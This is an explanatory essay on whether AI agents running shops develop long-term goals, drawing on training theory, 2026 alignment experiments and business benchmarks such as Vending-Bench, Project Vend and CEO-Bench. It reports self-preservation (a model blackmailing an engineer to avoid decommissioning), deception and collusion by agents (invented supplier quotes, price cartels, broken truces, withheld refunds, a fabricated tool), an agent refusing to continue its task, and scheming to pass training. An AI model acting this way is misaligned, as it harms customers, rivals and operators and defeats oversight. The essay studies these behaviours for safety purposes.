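Under a long-run average, an agent that earns nothing for ten years and $100 a day after that scores as well as one that earns $100 a day from the start. The effect of closing a shop for good depends on which days the trainer counts. If the trainer counts every day after closure as $0, the long-run average is zero however well the shop did before, and an agent that maximised this average would give up any finite sum to stay open. If the trainer counts only the days on which the agent had authority, closure doesn't lower the agent's average, but an agent that had a good December might prefer to stop before January pulls the average down.

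Both formulas define what the trainer measures, not what the agent will value. As Carlsmith points out, rewarding certain actions leaves open what objective, if any, the network ends up with. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, won't necessarily discount the future at that rate.

### Three lessons from one score

Suppose the developer trains the agent on simulated shops that run for 90 days, tells it to keep each one profitable, and rewards profit. A good agent makes about $9,000 per shop. It may have learned to follow its operator's current instruction, to get a high score, or to care about the shop's success for its own sake.

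| What the agent learned | The operator orders the shop to close | Nobody is scoring the agent any longer |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the current instruction | Closes it | Carries on as instructed |
| To get a high score | Closes it if it expects closing to score well | Unclear; may act as if it were still in training |
| To care about the shop's success | Has a reason to resist | Carries on, whether or not anyone asks |

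If no simulated operator ever closes a shop, the developer can't use training to tell these agents apart. In a simpler example from Carlsmith, an AI earns rewards for collecting gold coins in a ten-minute window. The goals "collect as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "collect as many coins as possible, ever" might earn the same reward. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence what happens then.

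Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to compare such candidate motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They expect training to strengthen a motive to the extent that acting on it leads to behaviour that training rewards.

An agent that wants a high score does very well on this test, because the score determines selection. An agent that cares about the shop can do equally well if it understands that a high score will get it a real shop to run. An agent that follows instructions does slightly worse whenever they conflict with the score. For example, if a simulated operator limits advertising to $150 but the score counts only profit, an agent that spends $200 may outscore one that obeys.

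Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that obedient agents are unlikely. What a model learned earlier from human text also matters, and developers' written descriptions of the behaviour they want may make obedience an easy motive to learn. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying the tricks that would have scored higher, so training never reinforces them.

A developer can also reward obedience during training. In one simulation in ten, the operator could order the shop to close on a random day, and the agent could then be scored on how promptly and tidily it closed the shop. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training". For example, if an AI may have learned to want gold things in general, the trainer puts it where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins and rewards it only for getting the coins. The method is limited to situations that the trainer can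 create, and the trainer can't create a real sixth year in charge of a shop.

An agent that wants a high score is less concerned with the distant future, but it is unclear what it would want once scoring stops. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably behave much as it did in training, perhaps because it couldn't rule out that somebody was still scoring it. They consider such agents easier to control than agents with long-term goals. A tester can look for score-seeking agents with an "honest test", which credibly offers a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse because accepting would give it away.

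Real agents may have a mixture of motives. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy work because it also wants to score well. The paper calls this somewhat similar to the current situation. Mallen and Shlegeris describe mixtures in which each motive applies only in certain contexts. An agent running a shop might follow orders about prices, seek a high rating when it writes reports, and deal with suppliers out of habit. Such an agent could work well for years and still be hard to predict in a new situation.

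### How a long-term goal could survive short training

An agent that cares about the shop's future should score lower at the end of an episode. On day 90 it would spend $500 on stock that it can't sell before the simulation ends. This would lower its score by about 6%, and training might then weaken its concern for the shop's future.

That penalty can easily disappear. A developer who credits the agent for unsold stock, to stop it from neglecting the future, no longer penalises the purchase. An agent that knows the simulation is about to end has no reason to buy the stock anyway. Some training may also tolerate the loss. Carlsmith calls this *slack*, and compares a finance firm that fires anyone who falls behind with one where the staff drink martinis at lunch and need to make a profit only sometimes. A goal that lowers the score by 6% might survive training as lax as the second firm.

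Developers may even deliberately train a model to pursue a long-term goal. They can't wait ten years to see whether a decision was good for a company, so they may reward decisions that look good for its long-term profit. Carlsmith argues that if they judge these decisions well enough, the best way for a model to earn the reward may be to actually aim for long-term profit. An overseer's ratings of each step, as in MONA, could therefore teach a long-term goal even though the model receives each reward immediately.

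Paul Christiano, replying to Barak and Edelman's essay on short-term AI, pointed out that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training, because training might otherwise change the goal. Very few short-term goals lead to equally good behaviour, and the main one is doing well in training itself. Training on short tasks could therefore push a model towards long-term goals once it was capable enough to follow this reasoning. Behavioural tests wouldn't easily correct this, since the AI would behave well in those too.

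Carlsmith calls an AI *scheming* if it seeks a high score to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that scoring well now will help it gain that power. A shop agent could care about the shop's future without meeting the other two conditions. It would then have no plan to deceive its trainers, and its goal would conflict with the operator's wishes only when the operator wanted to close the shop.

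Christiano called the counting argument speculative but plausible, and gave perhaps a 25% chance of a serious problem that came soon and resisted simple fixes. Edelman agreed that it was plausible but doubted that anyone could predict such tendencies without close analogies to real systems. He added that deception would have to be extremely consistent to defeat the essay's argument. Christiano answered that occasional deception could still be a problem if people couldn't tell which models were deceptive. One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected to counting arguments in general, because the number of possible goals is uninformative unless one knows which goals a neural network tends to learn. A network might also learn to seek reward because that takes less computation than working out each time how a high score will serve some distant end.

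Christiano's other argument seems more relevant to shops, because it starts with an ordinary attempt to fix a problem. Suppose that 95 of 100 trained agents care only about this quarter's score, and the other 5 care about the shop in the long run. The 95 hide complaints that won't surface until the quarter is over. A year later the developer discovers this and trains against it, which leaves the 5 unchanged. By punishing deception that took a year to discover, the developer has selected for agents that look at least a year ahead. Agents that just followed instructions would also survive, so the result depends on how many of them there were at the start.

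A developer can repeat this many times during an indefinite task. Each year that the shops stay open reveals problems that take longer to appear, and each correction extends the period over which good behaviour is rewarded.

### What the 2026 experiments found

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far good behaviour carries over from one situation to another. It used fictional scenarios in which a model with a strong assigned goal could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across the three kinds of scenario.

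In one sample, the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model then learned that staff were about to decommission it. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would end my ability to do so" and decided to blackmail an engineer. The model treated its operator's decision as a threat to the goal it had been given, and operators of shop agents have to worry about the same behavior.

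The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text, the rate fell to about 1%.
- Conversations in which the AI advised a *person* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

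The advice contained no tools, assigned goal or threat of shutdown, so the model had applied something it learned there to a very different setting. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encouraged it. Training in a simulated shop that rewards only profit might encourage it.

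Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is gloomier about experience at the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, which found that training can carry over broadly but that this depends on its details. The failure with Sonnet 4.5 would have been easy to miss because the model did well on the test that resembled its training.

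Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some hopeful evidence. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and nobody has an equally good benchmark for how an agent gives up a shop after six years.

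*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for broad carry-over. It suggests that a language model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a few good examples can affect behaviour everywhere, because they indicate what kind of character the model is playing. The shop agent would then act in year six as that character would.

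This may depend on the agent continuing to play the same character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An operator who gives the shop agent a new name and personality might therefore lose some of the benefit of its training.

### Six years is longer than any of these tests

The experiments tested models in short scenarios and conversations, and an agent that does well in short tests can still misbehave over a long job. An agent that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, if it faced one comparable temptation a week while running the shop, it would have a 61% chance of giving in at least once in six years. This assumes that the temptations in year six resemble the ones in the tests.

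What an agent learns in finite training may not carry over to a deployment without an end date. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had gaps, where it fell back on patterns from its pretraining text. That training may well not have covered the situation of an agent with thousands of pages of notes about a shop it has run for years. Such an agent could fall back on what people have written about founders, many of whom fight to keep their businesses open.

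The notes can also change the agent after training. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when many copies of a model share a memory, the ideas that last are those that lead later copies to preserve them. Some people worry that this favours long-term motives, since an agent that cares about the distant future has the most reason to influence its successors. Mallen and Shlegeris call such discussion quite speculative. Their follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which an agent has more opportunity to do in a long job.

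Being able to look inside the agent and find its goal would help testers. Reading its written reasoning is becoming less dependable, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic is therefore putting more work into monitors that read a model's internal activity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and questions whether there is an objective fact for such tools to find. An operator can partly set that dispute aside, because the operator needs to know whether the agent will close the shop when told to.

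A tester can get some evidence of how an agent would behave after six years of running a shop without waiting six years. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs the shop, and each session starts from notes from earlier sessions, so the tester can write six years of plausible notes, start the agent on them and order it to close the shop. Repeating the test with notes covering anywhere from one month to six years would show whether the agent becomes less willing to close as its apparent time in the job grows. The main weakness is that invented notes leave out whatever real agents would have written to influence their successors. Real notes from shops that have been open for a year or two would be better, and operators could start saving them now.

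## What agents have done when put in charge of a business

Researchers have been putting language models in charge of businesses since early 2025, first in simulations and then with real stock and customers. An agent can fail because it lacks the skill or because it stops pursuing the profit its operator asked for, and the two failures look much the same in the accounts. If Soares is right that skill at long tasks goes along with wanting things, agents that are better at running a business should also pursue profit more persistently, perhaps at other people's expense.

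### The agent that declared its business dead

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. A helper agent stood in for the person who fills the machine. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but could keep unlimited notes.

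Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, with unsold stock counted at cost.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped after (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 days |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 days |
| One human | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end, day 67 |
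| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 days |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 days |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 days |

The human had five hours and no preparation, and got through fewer simulated days than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so comparing their totals somewhat favors Claude. Claude made money in only three of its five runs, and every model had runs that failed.

The scores are now outdated. The failures are more useful, because Backlund and Petersson published what the agents wrote as things went wrong. The trouble usually began on the day a delivery was due. The agent had read the expected date in a supplier's email, assumed that morning that the goods had already arrived, and told its helper to stock the machine. The helper found nothing to stock, and the agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

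In Claude's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake and also wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the simulation. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness sent its usual reminder: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The agent refused, saying "The business is dead", although by its own count it still had $476. More than 600 messages later, the harness was still sending the reminder and the agent hadn't gone back to work.

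This failure began when the agent made a mistake about a delivery, and the agent then stopped pursuing its objective. It could still search the web and write emails, but it no longer accepted that it had a job. It gave up while the harness was still prompting it, whereas people who worry about long-term goals fear an agent that carries on after its operator has stopped asking. Even so, it spent its last active days trying to recover money for a business it thought it had closed.

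In its worst run, o3-mini kept pursuing its objective but stopped issuing commands correctly. It repeatedly announced that it would move on to the next day, but it typed the command as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. An agent can apparently also drop its objective and return to it within one run. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure and begged for something else to do. Much later, it worked out from the date on an old email that its stock had arrived, and it started selling again.

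Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the weakest models at running the shop and among the most aggressive. It checked its stock only once, before a supplier's goods arrived, and so concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

Lack of memory doesn't explain most of these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

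In another test, without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. An agent that wanted profit in Soares's sense would keep working without the fee.

### A real fridge and real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with a real fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, did the job for about a month. Anthropic's first report on the experiment, Project Vend, quotes the agent's instructions, which begin "You are the owner of a vending machine". This wording makes it harder to judge whether Claudius treated the business as its own, since the operator had told it to.

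Claudius lost money, mostly by being nice. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

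Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree. If so, Claudius had a persistent aim, to please whoever was typing, and that aim interfered with the goal in its prompt. This is close to what Soares predicts in his second claim, except that Claudius's substitute aim was obvious and cost the operator money from the start.

For two days Claudius also behaved as if it were a person. It invented a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist. It promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Then it noticed the date was April Fool's Day, decided that someone had played a joke on it, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

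By August, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

The most expensive episode was a "happy hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had taken on $493,345 of costs for $40 of revenue. Another customer had asked it to put scores for trust and business value in every message, and it seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making a profit.

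The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that, in general, reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track. This suggests that much of the trouble came from agents losing sight of their goal, since a reminder can't supply a missing skill. But Andon Labs also blamed poor judgement, and a weak desire for profit wouldn't explain failing to see that a car costs more than $1.

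Almost all the deception that Andon Labs found was meant to please a customer. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon basket for a human to approve. An employee who knew the tool didn't exist warned that lying could lead to a switch to a new model, close monitoring or permanent shutdown. The agent offered to stop using the tool, without admitting that it had never existed, and didn't try to prevent any of these consequences.

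Andon Labs also looked for signs of hidden aims. Staff asked the agents every day to reflect on their goals and gave them a supposedly private notebook, which the staff then read. They saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. One agent with the title of CEO wrote at length about its "empire" but took no action to match. This is somewhat reassuring, but the observations come from ordinary operation, and the company doesn't describe an experiment in which agents had a realistic chance to avoid being shut down.

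Project Vend improved in its second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's second report, from December 2025, the agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but it counts procedures such as the price lookup among the most effective changes.

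Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, to make it pursue profit harder. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Any operator who has one copy of a model review another copy's mandate runs the same risk.

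Neither agent guarded its control of the business very closely. While staff were voting on a name for the new boss, one of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene. An agent on one of Andon Labs' other machines created a board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. An owner with a lasting attachment to the business would presumably have been more careful.

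Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both phases of the set-up, and they found the agent even easier to persuade. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Cartels, broken truces and record profits

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer, harsher simulation from Andon Labs, in which the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In a multi-agent version called the Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

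The models are instructed to end with as much money as possible, and several pursued that goal aggressively. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals while avoiding refunds. According to Claude World, a website that summarises Andon Labs' findings, the model got a 40% discount from a supplier by saying it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from others. In the Arena, it persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

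Opus 4.8, released two models later, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run, reasoning that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

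Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena runs, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to join one. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence at best of a real difference between the models. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent rivals about six times as many emails, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

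The newest scores are from July 2026. Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 in the single-player test, about 18% of the estimated score for a good human strategy. Some news reports wrongly attributed this figure to the Arena. The Japanese site TechFeed reported Arena averages of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning a truce with Kimi K3, it didn't mention this for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes Sol's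 conduct as flawed too, since it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

| Model | How it treated others | How it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel | Far ahead of its rivals |
| Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Best in the single-player test as of June, but lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Refused cartels | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
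| Opus 4.8 | Joined some cartels, otherwise much more honest | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Lied to suppliers, started cartels | Below Opus 4.7, and last of three in the Arena |
| Opus 5 | Invented quotes, broke 11 agreements | Record in the single-player test, narrowly second in the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke two agreements | Narrowly first in the Arena |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were ruthless and succeeded, but Fable 5 behaved badly and lost. GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that an agent can be strong without being ruthless. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's claim that it won with clean tactics. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs' later finding about cartels supports his claim.

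The simulation may also make dishonesty more profitable than it would be in a real business. Chen and colleagues, who built CEO-Bench, point out that a language model plays the supplier in Vending-Bench and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. A wholesaler with a record of past orders would know that Opus 4.6 wasn't buying 500 units a month.

These results also don't settle whether profit had become the agents' own goal. Andon Labs had asked for as much money as possible, so an agent that follows instructions too literally would tell the same lies as one that wants money for its own sake. Christiano's test would help distinguish them. If Andon Labs ran the same year with an instruction to treat suppliers fairly and break even, an agent that still invented quotes would be pursuing something nobody had asked for. Opus 5 moved into wholesaling without being told to, and offered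 competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is only a hint of such a goal, because wholesaling also makes money and so fits the original instruction.

The models often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customers weren't real. Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. Five days before Andon Labs published its results on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model deceived people less than any of Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic used its standard audits, so the difference in results may be another case of an agent that behaves well in short tests and worse over a long, scored job.

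### Five hundred days as chief executive

CEO-Bench (Chen et al., June 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds after 500 days. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent can take any number of actions in each simulated week. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs to analyse a database of 19 tables. The best agents wrote code that forecast cancellations and future cash under different scenarios.

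The company's customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden limit on price and a minimum standard of quality. They subscribe if the product is good enough for the price and may leave if it no longer is. The agent can't see how satisfied they are and has to work it out from cancellations, support requests and complaints on simulated social media.

Mistakes take a long time to show. The expected number of new prospects is roughly the product of a reputation factor, several market conditions, and the combined effect of advertising and word of mouth. If the reputation factor halves, the same advertising brings in half as many prospects. Reputation also spreads between groups, so a company that neglects one big client can eventually lose ordinary subscribers. Competitors keep raising what customers expect. They copy general improvements quickly but take longer to match features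 made for a particular group.

Each model had three runs, starting each with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than that, and none of the three made money consistently. Many of the other models went bankrupt.

A program that follows fixed rules and contains no language model beat every model. This result is a reason to doubt that business benchmarks measure how much an agent wants to reach a goal. The program follows its rules for all 500 days, but it can't search for a way around an obstacle they don't cover. It presumably did well because its makers knew what kind of business it would run, an advantage they wouldn't have in a real market.

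The models also differed in how long they kept trying. Fable 5 was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and saving cash. Opus 4.8 explored widely, built up a cash reserve and then became more passive. It had more customers than Fable 5 at first but none by the middle of the simulation.

A company with no customers can still score well on day 500 if it has money left, though few people would want to own it after that. Whether or not Opus 4.8 meant to let the business fail, the scoring included no penalty for failing to keep it running, which is what an operator with an indefinite task would care about most.

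### Twenty machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, ties the agent's decisions to the cost of carrying them out. It puts one agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The machines stand in factories, colleges, housing blocks, shopping areas and offices, and share a warehouse. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products.

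Orders take three days to reach the warehouse, and a worker must then put the stock in a machine before it can sell. A visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Restocking all 20 machines every working day would cost 700 yuan a day, which adds up to the starting cash in 57 working days. An agent that visits too rarely runs out of popular items, but one that fills the machines to save on visits risks letting food expire. Selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

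The score is the agent's net assets at the end:

NA = B + Σ cₖhₖ

Here B is cash, cₖ is the purchase price of product k, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of it the agent owns, including those in transit. The second term is the value of the stock left at the end, so buying stock in the last week doesn't in itself lower the score.

Shi and colleagues based the simulated customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines. In a check against later sales, the simulation predicted total volume to within 0.7%, but its weekly figures for individual machines were typically much less accurate. They chose how customers would react to prices without checking this against real sales, so a pricing strategy that works in the simulation might not work as well outside it.

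The five models included recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of the five scored below a set of ordinary stock-control rules. Agents tried impossible actions, committed to too much stock, and were slow to turn what they had learned into a better policy. Extra stock and visits often cancelled out improvements in one part of the job. These failures look like a lack of skill, with no obvious sign that the agents had stopped pursuing profit.

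The ranking also changed when Shi and colleagues divided each model's returns by what it cost to run. A business owner pays that cost, so the agent with the highest score may not be the best one to use.

### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

The real businesses grew faster than their profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs had moved on to stores and cafés within a year of the office vending machine. These businesses have no final day when someone totals a score, so they come closest to an indefinite task.

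In mid-April 2026, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details for itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of the budget, some of it on one-time setup costs.

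Mona was worse at routine tasks than at one-off ones. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they were too far back for the model to read. If so, memory matters more here than in the first vending simulation, and a short log of recent orders might help more than a stronger focus on profit.

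Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, runs on Claude models. In August, on Luna's recommendation, the store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna had repeatedly warned the worker before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. It adds that agents like Luna have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them.

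Luna behaved very differently from the agents that formed cartels in the Arena, although they all ran on Claude models. A simulation prompts the agent every day, and the only people in it are characters with a few fixed habits. In the shop, Luna has to notice for itself when something needs doing, and some of its persistence comes from the humans around it. They also make it harder for Luna to harm anyone, since its recommendation to sack someone went through a person before it was carried out.

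Andon Market doesn't seem to be prospering either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the account of an SFGate journalist who visited in September and found no customers, nothing useful to buy, and a shop that was losing money fast. This account is based on one visit to a new shop, and many shops run by people have a similar first year.

### After the last day

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would treat a business as its own after the job ended. The simulations stop after 2,000 messages, 180 days, a year or 500 days. The program then stops calling the model, so the model has no chance to hand over the business or try to keep control of it.

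CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 end on a fixed day and score agents only on money, so an agent raises its score by refusing any investment that pays off after that day, as the weekly shop agent did with the phone cases. A top score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent can look after a business that has to stay open.

Andon Labs could use its existing simulation to test whether an agent will give up a business when told to. On day 300 of the simulated year, the agent could learn from an email that the owner was thinking of closing the business. On day 330, the owner would order it to close, but leave the bank account and supplier logins working until day 365. Before the order, researchers could check whether the agent slanted its reports or spent money to change the owner's mind. After the order, they could check whether it refunded customers and stopped, or found a reason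 to order more stock. Some runs should leave out the words "You are the owner", because an agent told that it owns the business may resist closing it only to play that role.

The real shops may provide a slower version of the same test. Luna's lease lasts three years, and if the shop keeps losing money, Andon Labs will eventually have to tell Luna to close it.

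## How agents reinterpret and widen open-ended mandates

An agent told to "keep this online shop profitable" may do things nobody asked for long before its operator decides to close the shop. Suppose it starts selling screen protectors alongside the phone cases, opens a second shop on another marketplace a month later, and then emails customers asking them to oppose a new delivery tax. The agent can describe each step as a way to protect profits, but by the end it is pursuing more than its operator assigned. This is *mandate widening*, and an agent can do it by reinterpreting its mandate or by adding to it.

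### Where interpretation becomes overreach

An agent can't just stick to the wording of such a short mandate, because five words don't settle whether the shop may sell other goods, how many years of profit matter or how hard to compete with a rival. Even with a page of rules, the agent would eventually face something they didn't cover and have to use its own judgment. Doing nothing wouldn't avoid this. An agent that let the shop run out of stock because nobody had mentioned finding a new supplier would also have misread its mandate.

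Researchers have no agreed way to tell a sensible interpretation from a bad one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this an open challenge. Testers lack a general criterion for distinguishing an agent that adapts its priorities to new intelligence from one that has drifted into pursuing a mistaken reading of what its commander wanted.

The shop's operator can largely assess a new aim by asking whether they would recognise it as part of what they asked for, whether the agent told them about it, and whether it needs powers they never granted.

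| What the agent does | Would the operator recognise the aim? | Did the agent disclose it? | Does it need new powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks screen protectors and reports it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opens a second shop and reports it | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, a new account |
| Emails customers about the tax and doesn't report it | No | No | No |

Software can enforce the limits on powers, for example by blocking new accounts. That would stop the second shop but not the tax campaign, which needs only the customer inbox. Only the operator can say whether they recognise an aim, and they can't do so until they hear about it.

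An agent can overreach by reading as well as by acting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives examples of one agent that phones an airport when nobody requested a call and another that reads its user's bank activity to help budget for a trip. An agent running a shop with the bank login could study its owner's private spending without any additional access.

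### Drifting from a goal and enlarging it

*Goal drift* means that an agent moves away from its assigned goal, as the agents in AI Village did when they neglected theirs to work on spreadsheets. An agent that widens its mandate still pursues the assigned goal, but pursues other things too. Drift usually costs the operator money, so falling profits eventually reveal it, whereas widening can raise profits and may please an operator who checks nothing else.

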